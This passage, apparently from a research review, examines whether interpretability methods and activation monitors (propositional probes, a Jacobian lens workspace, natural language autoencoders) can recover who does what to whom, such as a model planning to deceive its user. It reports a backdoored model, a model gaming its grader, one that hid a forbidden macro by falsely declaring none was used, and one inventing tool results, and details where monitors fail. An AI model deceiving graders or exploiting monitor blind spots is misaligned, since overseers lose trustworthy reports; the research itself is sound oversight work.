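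They then tried sentences that attach two facts to one word, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at identifying who prepares what, and several much larger models often made mistakes. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually got even the combined sentences right. Their activations are not public, so we can't tell whether they store both facts at one token or avoid the problem some other way.

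### What a dictionary of single activations can name

Suppose a text says that agent A has the administrator password and agent B has the guest password. The token "administrator" carries the identifier c(0). A sparse autoencoder might learn an entry for c(0), and a researcher who looked at many examples would probably label it "first item in a list". The label would be correct, but we could not learn from it who has the password, just as we cannot learn from "administrator password(x)" alone what x stands for. To find out, we have to find the name that carries the matching identifier, b(0).

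Wattenberg and Viégas describe a worse possibility, in which a network assigns identifiers almost at random for each text. This could work in principle because identifiers only have to differ from one another within a text. No direction would then recur across texts, so neither dictionary learning nor an ordinary probe could find them.

The evidence since then is less discouraging. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts that gave several facts about each of several things, such as a table's country of manufacture and its country of design. From the activation of each answer word, a linear method could read two numbers, which gave the entity's and the relation's places in order of first mention. Plotted together, these numbers formed a rough grid, and moving an activation across the grid changed which question the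 word answered. The activations therefore carry some information about binding, although it amounts to a coordinate such as "second entity, first relation". Directions fitted to texts on one subject transferred unevenly to others until Dai and colleagues corrected for the average shift between subjects.

Wattenberg and Viégas propose training dictionaries on the differences between tokens' activations. This would at least involve two tokens, but if b(k) and c(k) were equal, subtraction would cancel the identifiers of a matching pair and not those of a mismatched pair. The dictionary would then have entries for mismatched pairs but none for matching ones. Multiplication suits the task better, because the inner product of two identifiers is large when they match. Attention heads compare tokens in much the same way, and so do the propositional probes that Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt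 introduced in 2024.

Several earlier results about single vectors don't carry over to a network that binds by reference. The crosstalk formula limits how many pairs fit in one vector, but here each pair has its own tokens, and the difficulty is telling the identifiers apart. So if a model's answers get worse as a list grows, that isn't evidence that it compresses the list into one vector. Tensor products grow rapidly with depth, but this doesn't rule out deeply nested sentences here, since the words can stay at their own tokens. And when a readout of one activation fails on minimal pairs, the network may still have the binding, spread over two tokens. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' image model, in which the patches together held far more binding information than the summary token.

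The older results apply wherever a single vector must represent all the bindings, as in CLIP or in a monitor that reads only the last token. McCoy and colleagues' experiments on GPT-OSS are an intermediate case, since their best formula gave each token several bound pairs. Bogdan and Lindsey's results raise the question of which copies of these pairs the network reads, and replacing all the copies at once cannot answer it.

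## Telling real compositional structure from a description that fits anything

McCoy and colleagues' formula fits GPT-OSS's activations well, but a good fit is informative only if the formula could have failed to fit. In the 1990s, formal semanticists had to deal with a proof that their principle of compositionality can never fail unless something else is held fixed. Interpretability researchers have since found a similar problem in tests that edit activations.

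### Making any meanings compositional

Zadrozny (1994), in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proves that any assignment of meanings can be turned into a compositional one from which the original meanings are recoverable. One of Zadrozny's examples is the idiom "high seas". Here is a toy language with four phrases:

| Phrase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| high wall | a tall wall |
| high tower | a tall tower |
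| high seas | the open sea, far from any coast |
| high oceans | oceans with a high water level |

Suppose "seas" and "oceans" mean exactly the same on their own. A function that combines the meaning of "high" with that shared meaning can return only one result, but the table gives "high seas" and "high oceans" different meanings. The meanings in the table are therefore not compositional.

Zadrozny replaces each meaning with a lookup table. The table for an expression lists its old meaning under its own name. It also has an entry for every expression that can follow it, which leads to the table for the resulting phrase. If m gives the old meanings and μ the new ones,

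μ(seas) = {seas → m(seas)}

μ(oceans) = {oceans → m(oceans)}

μ(high) = {high → m(high), μ(wall) → μ(high wall), μ(tower) → μ(high tower), μ(seas) → μ(high seas), μ(oceans) → μ(high oceans)}

The new meanings of "seas" and "oceans" differ because each contains the word itself, so "high" can now return a different result for each. For any expressions s and t that form a phrase, the tables satisfy

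μ(s t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s)

The first equation makes the new meanings compositional, and the second lets us look up the old ones. Both equations hold for any m. Requiring the new meanings to be computable would not exclude such tables, because μ is computable whenever the language and m are. But the tables contain only what somebody put into them, so if we add the word "gate" to the language, we cannot work out what "high gate" means from the table for "high".

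### What the critics wanted to hold fixed

In *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, Westerståhl (1998) counts meanings as compositional exactly when replacing a part with another that has the same meaning never changes the meaning of the whole. Zadrozny's tables pass this test because they give every expression a different meaning, which leaves nothing to replace. Westerståhl points out that pairing each expression with its old meaning, as in ("seas", m(seas)), achieves the same in one line, and that nobody would think this revealed anything about language.

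According to Lappin and Zadrozny's *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, Kazmi and Pelletier also objected in 1998 that the tables are not the meanings the semantics was supposed to describe, and that mapping every expression to itself would work just as well. Lappin and Zadrozny reply that semanticists have replaced simple meanings with functions since Montague. They also prove that a variant of the construction gives the same new meaning to any two expressions that are interchangeable everywhere. "Seas" and "oceans" are not interchangeable after "high", so every compositional semantics has to distinguish them.

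That last point is correct, but anyone who makes it accepts most of the critics' argument. Compositionality rules something out once we require "seas" and "oceans" to keep the same meaning. The philosopher Szabó likewise calls the principle empty only for someone who ignores all constraints from grammar and vocabulary.

Zadrozny's own remedy is to restrict the operations. If a numeral is built by putting each new digit on the right, its new value is 10 times the old value plus the digit. Zadrozny proves that if each new digit goes on the left instead, no polynomial in the old value and the digit gives the new value. Westerståhl's test shows that no other operation on them does either, because 7 and 07 have the same value, but putting a 1 in front gives 17 and 107.

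A modest change of meaning solves this. Let the meaning of a numeral be a pair (n, p), where n is its value and p is 10 for one digit, 100 for two, and so on. Putting the digit d in front gives (d × p + n, 10 × p). For example, 7 means (7, 10) and 07 means (7, 100), so putting a 1 in front gives values of 17 and 107. This also gives 7 and 07 different meanings, but the rule determines the value of every longer numeral.

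Semanticists made a similar change for pronouns. "A man is walking in the park" is true in the same situations as "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park", but only the first can be followed naturally by "He whistles". Groenendijk and Stokhof made such texts compositional by adopting a dynamic notion of meaning that includes what a sentence makes available to later ones, as the theories of Kamp and Heim do. So changing the meanings isn't a mistake in itself, and it is worthwhile if the new meanings predict cases beyond those used to construct them.

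### Aligning any algorithm with a network

Editing activations seems to be a stricter test than fitting a description to them. To check whether a network follows some algorithm, researchers choose an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns an activation into another vector of the same length. Certain entries of the new vector stand for the algorithm's variables, such as who the agent is. Researchers run the network on two inputs and copy one variable's entries from the second run into the first. They then convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and let the network continue. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these edits after which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give.

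In recent work φ is usually an orthogonal matrix, in keeping with the linear representation hypothesis. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with every network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
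- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable one of its own and leave at least one spare in every layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable, though they acknowledge that there are networks for which the second or third fails.

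Suppose the algorithm finds the agent of "the model deceives the user" and then names it. Each input has a different activation, so φ can put the agent in one entry and use the spare entries to identify the whole input. An edit changes the agent entry from "model" to "user", while the spare entries still identify the original sentence. No ordinary input produces this combination, so φ⁻¹ can map it to an activation that makes the network answer "user". The map can therefore contain the right response to every edit, just as Zadrozny's table for "high" contains the meaning of every phrase.

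Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of vectors have the same relation (equal or unequal). With an orthogonal matrix, accuracy for two of the three algorithms they tested fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the relevant variables are no longer there. With a nonlinear map, accuracy for those two algorithms was nearly perfect in every layer, and it was above 80% even in a network with random weights. For the third algorithm, which copies the first input, no map did better than about 50%. They suspect that their nonlinear map was too small.

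They then used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, on texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps reached near-perfect accuracy in models of every size, even with random weights, which leave the models unable to do the task at all. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but the problem also occurs in networks that can't.

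In Zadrozny's result and in that of Sutter and colleagues, a translation supplies the structure it was supposed to reveal. Zadrozny replaces the meanings, while Sutter and colleagues keep the network and the algorithm fixed and change only how the activations are described. Zadrozny's theorem also needs no assumptions about the meanings, but its tables have no entries for new phrases. The alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues learned did work on new test examples, including in random networks, so an ordinary test set does not show whether the map supplied the structure.

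The theorem does not undermine McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS, because they fitted their formula to reproduce activations rather than to make edits succeed, and because the formula can only be a sum of linearly transformed bound pairs plus a constant.

### Limiting what the description can do

Philosophers have long known a version of this problem. If a system implements a computation whenever some mapping connects their states, then almost any system implements almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also require the mapping to preserve the effects of interventions. They argue that questions such as which mappings to allow are best approached through generalisation and prediction. The results on random networks support this view, since they show that preserving the effects of interventions is not enough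 if the mapping is flexible.

An obvious remedy is to restrict the map, and Zadrozny's numerals show why this helps. A polynomial of unlimited degree can match any finite list of values, including wrong ones. A more restricted rule might require the value of a numeral to be a × (the value of the part before the last digit) + b × (the last digit) + c. The values of 12, 20 and 35 then fix a = 10, b = 1 and c = 0, and every other numeral is a test that the rule could fail.

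Researchers studying networks usually allow only linear maps, which can be too strict if the network stores something nonlinearly. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even some linear maps connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable the researcher is looking for. In one example with a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

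Another remedy is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. This matters for simple readouts too, because a random network carries a lot of information about its input. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained linear probes to identify the objects in two-object scenes from CLIP's image vectors. The probes were 96% accurate for the trained encoder and 71% accurate for the same encoder with random weights.

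One can also penalise complex maps. Researchers who used probes debated how to do this some years earlier. Some measured how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and others counted the bits needed to describe both the probe and its mistakes. Sutter and colleagues point out that nobody found a principled way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. Comparing maps of different complexity is still informative. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect before training began and remained so throughout. One- and two-layer maps became perfect only later, and a linear map came close only in the fully trained model. Training evidently makes the variable easier to read, which the eight-layer map's score alone would not have shown.

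The most direct remedy is to test the description on combinations held out when fitting it. Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map on texts with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on texts with another set.

### Withholding pairs from the formula

McCoy and colleagues applied this remedy to their tensor product formulas, which can fit even a code with no shared parts. They left some word-role pairs out of the fit. For instance, they might fit the formula for a list-copying network only on lists that don't have C in third position. If the network builds its code for "C in third position" from a code for C and a code for third position, they can estimate both from the other lists and combine them to predict the code for the missing pair. The formula can't predict that code if it is unrelated to the network's codes for other pairs.

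Chance performance is surprisingly high in this test. Take the list A M C D Q W, and suppose that A, C and D are in positions where the formula has never seen them. The formula may still get M, Q and W right. That leaves three letters and three empty places, which can be matched in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so a guess is right one time in six. With n withheld pairs, the baseline is 1/n!:

| Withheld pairs | Best accuracy without shared codes |
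|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 4% |

A list with only one withheld pair therefore tests nothing, because the one remaining letter must go in the one remaining place. McCoy and colleagues checked the method on artificial networks whose codes they knew. The formula generalised only when the code had shared parts.

When more pairs were withheld, the networks trained on lists had average accuracy well above the baseline, except for the standard transformer that alternates letters from the two ends of a list. Some kinds of network varied a lot between training runs. All seven language models passed the test for the vectors of periods that follow lists and sentences. GPT-OSS passed on syllogisms, code and the three sentence tasks, but not on arithmetic.

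The edits that replaced one number with another inside GPT-OSS nearly always changed the answer correctly, even though there is no good evidence that numbers and roles have separate codes in this arithmetic task. This is possible because swapping one complete pair of number and role for another requires only that each pair have a consistent code. The arithmetic failure does not prove that the codes are unrelated, since noise could also produce it, but it means that successful edits cannot replace a test on withheld pairs.

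McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs only from the formula, so the networks may have seen them in training. Passing the test therefore shows that a network's codes for familiar combinations share parts, but not that the network could handle a new combination.

### Regular codes without generalisation

Older benchmarks withheld combinations from the network's own training data. In SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018, a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In one test, it learns "jump" only as a command on its own and then has to translate "jump twice". In COGS, from Kim and Linzen's study with the "hedgehog" sentences, a network translates sentences into formal representations of their meaning. Standard networks of the time did very well on familiar combinations but often failed on new ones. These results are for small networks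 trained from scratch on one task, not for the language models of 2026.

McCoy and colleagues use word2vec, a method from 2013, to explain how a network can have a regular code and still fail on new combinations. Word2vec learns a table with a separate vector for each word. In a well-known example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". This regularity arises because training adjusts all four entries to fit the same patterns of text. If the training text never contained "queen", training would not move its entry to the right place. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that larger networks work this way, and they leave the question to future research.

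CLIP seems to have real compositional structure. Uselis and colleagues estimated a vector for each object, such as a red cube, by averaging CLIP's vectors for all the scenes that contained it. The sum of two such object vectors explained 75% of the variance in image vectors on one dataset and 90% in caption vectors, compared with 47% for random weights in both cases. When they subtracted one object's vector from a scene's vector and added another's, the result matched the intended new scene essentially every time on rendered scenes of coloured shapes.

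The vector for a scene is close to the sum of the vectors for its objects. Most of an object's vector is in turn a sum of vectors for its concepts, such as red and cube, but the part that identifies the object is not. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept vectors from the image vectors, probes' accuracy on concepts fell from 94% to 5%, but they still identified the objects 85% of the time. Subtracting the object vectors reduced object accuracy to 1%. This explains how Koishigarina and colleagues could read bindings (which concepts belong to which object) from each of CLIP's encoders, although the idealised CLIP that only adds concept vectors doesn't encode them.

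To test whether CLIP builds the vector for a red cube by a rule that also covers other objects, the team trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from a list of the concepts in each object. They used between 10% and 90% of the possible objects for training and tested on scenes containing only the others. When the training set included more than 30% of the objects, probes could read the right concepts from the predicted vectors more than 80% of the time. But the probes could identify the right objects at most 20% of the time for images, and only slightly more often for captions. Other prediction methods gave similar results.

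CLIP's code for objects therefore looks close to memorised, with a separate entry for each combination, even though the entries add up neatly within a scene. Uselis and colleagues think this is why its image and caption encoders disagree. There is no reason to expect encoders that memorise to agree on new objects, as they would if they followed the same simple rule. Failing to find a simple rule does not prove that none exists, and the team notes that its measure of complexity depends on the prediction method. Koishigarina and colleagues' probes did generalise to new combinations, but these were presumably new pairings of familiar objects, since a classifier for the cube's colour could hardly learn to answer "red" without seeing a red cube.

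### Learning a rule for new objects

A model can compress a scene into one vector without memorising. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of transformer encoders from scratch on artificial scenes with up to two objects. Each object had a value for each of several concepts, and the training scenes contained only some of the possible objects. The test used only objects that had never appeared in training. The wrong answers were objects with concept values swapped between the two in the scene, so a model that represented the scene as a bag of concepts could not identify the right ones.

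With 400 possible objects, the models generalised well after seeing about half of them. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was generally enough, but in the largest setting, with 125,000 objects, accuracy was below chance at 30% and nearly perfect at 40%. The models learned to recognise the concepts in new objects much earlier than they learned to recognise the objects themselves.

To see what rule the successful models had learned, the team compared formulas for predicting their scene vectors. A plain sum of concept vectors predicted the concepts but not the objects. Adding elementwise products of concept vectors made it possible to predict new objects too. A small example shows why. Let

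red = (1, 2), blue = (2, 1), cube = (1, 3), sphere = (3, 1)

and write ∗ for the elementwise product. Then

red ∗ cube + blue ∗ sphere = (1, 6) + (6, 1) = (7, 7)

blue ∗ cube + red ∗ sphere = (2, 3) + (3, 2) = (5, 5)

The four vectors sum to (7, 7) for both scenes, so addition alone cannot distinguish them. The products differ between the scenes, and anyone who knows the vectors for "blue" and "cube" can compute the vector for a blue cube without having seen it.

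Across about 500 models, the better a model handled new objects, the better a product formula described it. The same formula almost completely failed to predict the objects in CLIP's vectors. This is good evidence that the successful models combine concepts by something like multiplication, as Smolensky and the designers of vector-symbolic architectures proposed. But it does not show that they use one of those schemes, because the best formula multiplied the concepts of both objects together in a single product, whereas a tensor product representation multiplies within each pair and adds the results.

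We can't infer from these experiments how many combinations a language model must see before it binds new ones reliably. The share of objects a model had to see in training depended on how many were possible, and the artificial scenes showed all training objects about equally often. In ordinary text, some words appear in a given role very often and others almost never, so a model might learn a rule for common combinations and still treat rare ones as separate items.

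## Whether activation monitors can tell who does what to whom

An AI system that plans to deceive its own users is a rare combination of common concepts, so a model might not represent it by any general rule. A monitor for such plans must also recover more than the concepts. All of these sentences contain model, user, plan and deceive:

| Sentence | What differs from the first | Should an alarm sound? |
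|---|---|---|
| The model plans to deceive the user. | – | Yes |
| The user plans to deceive the model. | Agent and target | No |
| The model does not plan to deceive the user. | Negation | No |
| The user fears that the model plans to deceive the user. | Attitude | Not on this evidence alone |

Attitudes such as planning and fearing take a whole proposition as an argument. "The model plans to deceive the user" can be written as plans(model, deceives(model, user)), and "the user fears that the model plans to deceive them" puts this formula inside fears(user, …). A monitor also has to distinguish what a model intends from what it is reading about. A model that summarises a novel about a deceptive robot presumably represents the deception too, but it has no plan to deceive anyone.

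### Propositional probes

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) try to read whole propositions from activations. Their texts give the country, occupation and preferred food of each of two people, and the probes are meant to return facts such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

Linear probes first check each token for 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. To pair the words they find, the method compares binding identifiers, the marks shared by tokens that belong together. This requires knowing which directions hold the identifiers, and Feng and colleagues find those directions as follows:

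1. Take a text such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore."
2. Move both names' identifiers to their midpoint, and do the same for the countries. The network can no longer tell who lives where, so it gives the right answer with probability 0.5.
3. Push the first name's activation by a vector x and the second's by −x. Push the countries by y and −y.
4. Measure F(x, y), the new probability of the right answer. It rises above 0.5 only if x and y match as identifiers.

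The matrix of second derivatives, H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF, shows which directions match. They keep its 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, as the columns of a matrix U, with their strengths in a diagonal matrix S. The similarity of two activations s and t is then

d(s, t) = sᵀUS²Uᵀt

and the method assigns each country, food and occupation to the name with the highest similarity.

Feng and colleagues used Tulu-2-13b, a chat model built on Llama 2. They trained the word probes on fixed templates and tested the whole method on short stories and their Spanish translations. For comparison, they asked the model directly about each person. In the table, overlap is the number of facts on both the true list and the returned list, divided by the number on at least one of them.

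| Text | Asking: all six facts right | Probes: all six right | Asking: overlap | Probes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Stories after "Always answer the opposite." | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, backdoored model | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to oversight. The added instruction ruined the model's answers but left the probes' results unchanged. In the backdoored model, which was trained to answer wrongly about Spanish texts, the probes still recovered most of the facts. A list with all the right words but random pairings would overlap by only about a third, so 0.68 does reflect binding. In a third test, on people whose occupations go against gender stereotypes, the probes were less biased than the model's answers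 but still showed some bias, so stereotypes apparently affect how the network binds as well as how it answers.

Many of the errors on stories come from the word probes. If the probes' errors were independent, all four would be right about 68% of the time, so the pairing would be fully right in roughly four-fifths of those cases.

The method has trouble with unusual word order. When texts introduced two friends and then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former", it got both facts right only 44% of the time. Independent random pairings would give 25%, and pairing strictly by order would give zero. Allowing each name only one country raised the figure to 76%. With three people, the similarity did not clearly separate the second from the third.

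The greater difficulty for a monitor is that these facts have no real roles to tell apart. A country can only be where somebody lives, so the type of word determines the relation, whereas in "the model deceives the user" either participant could fill either role. The similarity is also symmetric, d(s, t) = d(t, s), so a high value for "model" and "user" would indicate that they belong to the same event but not which one deceives the other. Feng and colleagues leave such roles to future work. Their probes also recover only what the text states, which an overseer could learn by reading the text or having another model read it.

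They got mostly similar results with Llama-2-13b-chat, but both models date from 2023. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies the newer, larger Llama-3.1-70B on texts about objects moving between boxes. Its probes could not read the contents of all the boxes from the final token's activation, so a monitor that reads only that token would miss much of what the text describes.

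### The verbalizable workspace

A method from July 2026 needs no list of names or countries. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for the part of an activation that disposes a model to use particular words, now or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, builds on the idea behind Hernandez and colleagues' relation matrices, but it averages over a thousand varied prompts instead of a few examples of one relation:

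J = the average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

Here h_t is the activation at token t in the layer under study, and h_final,t′ is the final-layer activation at the same token or a later one. Averaging over prompts and token positions removes what is specific to one context. Multiplying J by the model's output matrix W, which turns final activations into a score for every token, gives one lens vector per token. The inner product of an activation with the lens vector for "soccer" approximately measures how strongly the activation disposes the model to output "soccer".

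There are more lens vectors than dimensions, so some sum of them could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, usually at most 25, with positive weights:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

They call the set of such sums the J-space and interpret it as a workspace that many parts of the network read from and write to. The J-space accounts for little of what the network represents. When they computed concept vectors from prompts such as "Tell me about lightning", the J-space part accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of a vector's variance. For whole activations, the share varied by layer but never exceeded 10%.

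This small part has a large effect on the model's answers. The team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then replaced that item's vector with another item's. Swapping only the J-space parts of the vectors put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping only the much larger remainder did so in 5%. In a model trained to exploit biases in its own grading, the lens returned "reward" and "bias".

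A readout of "reward" and "bias" does not show who is biased or who gets the reward. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens treats the workspace as a flat collection of concepts. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, and they leave open whether the workspace has further structure. They also do not claim that monitoring the workspace is sufficient, because well-practised computations can bypass it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* also calls the lens an imperfect approximation, but says it could become a standard tool for auditors.

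The formula alone doesn't settle the question about roles. The weights could mark them, for example if the deceiver always got the larger weight, but this has to be tested.

### Looking for roles in the workspace

Dawlah and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, the last of which is trained to follow instructions. Their sentences come in families of four, in which a noun's role and its position vary independently. After each sentence they ask, for example, "Who treated someone?" and compare the probabilities of the two nouns:

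| Sentence | Doctor's role | log(P(doctor) / P(lawyer)) |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | agent | 8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | agent | 8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | patient | −2.38 |

The sign follows the role in all four, so in this family the network has worked out who treated whom. The main test used 2,400 sentences with three pairs of nouns: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger. Linear probes then had to read a noun's role from the activation at the end of the sentence or from part of that activation:

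| Model | Full stream | All but the J-space part | Random subspace of equal rank | J-space part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 98.9% | 98.4% | 64.3% | 58.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 97.5% | 94.9% | 58.9% | 57.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 97.8% | 97.4% | 59.0% | 57.4% |

Guessing gives 50%. The J-space part uses only 16 lens vectors, and any 16 dimensions would lose a lot of information, so the random subspace is an important control. The J-space part did slightly worse than the random subspace in every model, and quadratic probes did not help. So a monitor that reads these sentences through the lens would have almost no information about roles, although the network has that information.

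The near-perfect scores for the full stream also need qualifying, because those probes were trained and tested on the same pair of nouns. When Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on two pairs and tested them on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence was 28% for the full stream and 32% for the J-space part, both worse than guessing. They attribute the reversal to the probing setup, since it affected every source.

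A role-filler code would explain a drop in accuracy to 50%, but not to 28%. If an activation contains doctor ⊗ agent, the direction that separates the doctor's two roles is doctor ⊗ (agent − patient). A probe along that direction returns the same value whatever the driver's role is, if the vectors for drivers and doctors are perpendicular. In either case, a probe that works for doctors and nurses cannot simply be reused for models and users.

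Transfer was better at the noun's own token, reaching 59% to 64% for the full stream and 51% to 52% for the J-space part. In Qwen, a random subspace reached 71%, more than the full stream that contains it. With only three pairs of nouns, these figures are probably too noisy to rank the sources.

### What the edits and ablations add

Dawlah and colleagues also pushed activations along a direction they had fitted for each noun's role. In Gemma-3-12B, a push towards "agent" raised the log-odds of the model naming that noun by 0.94, a push towards "patient" lowered it by 0.99, and a random push had almost no effect. The pushes may have changed the noun's role, or just how likely the model was to say the noun.

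They separated the two by measuring the gap between a noun's log-odds in sentences where it is the agent and in sentences where it is the patient. An edit that only makes "doctor" more likely overall raises both and leaves the gap unchanged. An edit that makes the doctor the agent should have more effect where the doctor was the patient, so the gap should shrink. It didn't shrink in any model. The small changes that did occur resembled those from pushing along the direction for a noun that was not in the sentence.

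This negative result is weak evidence because Dawlah and colleagues' edits failed a test of whether they were strong enough. Swapping the lens vectors for two nouns, such as "doctor" and "nurse", should make the model treat one as the other, but it raised the probability of the other noun by at most 0.0048, and the team had required 0.05. The edits may have been too limited, since they changed one token in one layer, whereas Gurnee and colleagues made their swaps at every token.

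The last experiment removed the ten most active lens directions from the activation and compared the damage on questions about roles with the damage on simpler questions about the participants. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing them at the noun's token lowered accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%. The margin on role questions shrank by 27.5 percentage points more than the margin on the simpler ones. When a random subspace was removed instead, the difference was 0.6 points. Three versions of the lens gave similar results. Qwen showed almost no such damage.

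Dawlah and colleagues count Gemma-3-12B as a second model without damage, but that seems too strong. At the noun's token the difference was 27.3 points, compared with 10.1 for a random subspace, and nearly the same as in the larger Gemma-3-27B-IT. They excluded this result because the two kinds of question were not equally hard for the model already. That leaves only the test at the end of the sentence, where even Gemma-3-27B-IT showed no damage. So one model showed damage, one did not, and one is undecided. The model with damage is also the only one trained to follow instructions, and the team cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of the model's size.

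The sentences may also have required little use of the workspace. Each describes a single event, with no plans or beliefs and nothing at stake. The strongest lens words were partly noise and partly grammatical terms such as "noun", "pronoun" and "Passive", as if the sentences came from a grammar exercise. The question about roles came after the sentence, so it could not influence the activations the probes read. That could matter, because Gurnee and colleagues found that the question a model has to answer affects what enters the workspace. When they asked for the part of speech of a passage's next word before showing the passage, "adjective" appeared in the lens, but it did not when they asked only for the word itself. A model planning a deception might likewise load the roles into its workspace.

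### Activations turned into sentences

Unlike a list of words, a sentence can express a role. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model to translate between activations and text. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description of under 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, is trained to reproduce h from the description alone. Training starts from summaries that another model wrote, then uses reinforcement learning to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the reconstruction. The autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance in activations.

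The descriptions can include a model's attitudes. In one training run, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro against its instructions, then set a variable declaring that it had used none. The autoencoder described this as a trick to mislead a grader. The description has the roles right, but they could be inferred from the words alone, since a grader has no reason to mislead anyone with a variable in the model's script.

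Descriptions also contain many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions get themes right more reliably than details. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records might cite a chronicle that the text never mentions. Reversing who did what to whom is the same kind of error, because the theme is right but a detail is wrong.

The training objective does little to prevent descriptions from omitting or reversing roles. Suppose the activation for "the model deceives the user" is c + b and the one for its reversal is c − b, where c is what the two share. A description that leaves out the roles allows a reconstruction of c, with a squared error of ‖b‖². If b accounts for 1% of the variance, the omission adds only one percentage point of error. Reversed roles could add four, since ‖2b‖² = 4‖b‖², but only while the reconstructor uses the roles in the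 description. If the verbalizer often gets them wrong, the reconstructor will learn to ignore them and return c every time. Wrong roles then add no more error than missing ones, so the objective does not reward correcting them.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, audited a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time in its descriptions and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, since the method also missed most cases of a topic that the activation was known to contain. Many details also seem to be missing from the activations themselves, so the verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, may be filling them in. In small artificial settings, Dingeto also found the opposite fault, where the reconstructor depended on false wording that had become a private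 code between it and the verbalizer. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that a sentence can identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

None of this tests roles directly. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) use word analogies to test whether descriptions are compositional. They combined activations as in king − man + woman and checked whether the description contained "queen". At the most informative token, the description contained the target word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never contained the subtracted word. This is good evidence that the verbalizer follows addition and subtraction, but a sum of word vectors does not record who did what.

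*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes another test, which is closer to what an overseer wants. The researchers give a Qwen model clerical tasks that a broken tool makes impossible, and keep the cases where the model invents a result without admitting it. A judge then looks in the autoencoder's descriptions for signs that the model knows the result is false. The phrase "mock license records" counts as a sign, though it doesn't indicate whether the model or someone else made up the records. The results also varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use them to compare autoencoders.

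A verbalizer may also guess who did what from what is plausible. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that its verbalizer starts as a copy of the monitored model and therefore shares its expectations. A verbalizer that recovers only "hacker", "steal" and "password" from an activation can still write a correct sentence. Given "model", "user" and "deceive", it might write either "the model deceived the user" or "the user deceived the model", depending on which is more common in its training text. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) curb the growth of unsupported claims by training on the whole range of activations that fit a description. That might help with roles, but they don't measure role errors separately.

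### What a sound test would contain

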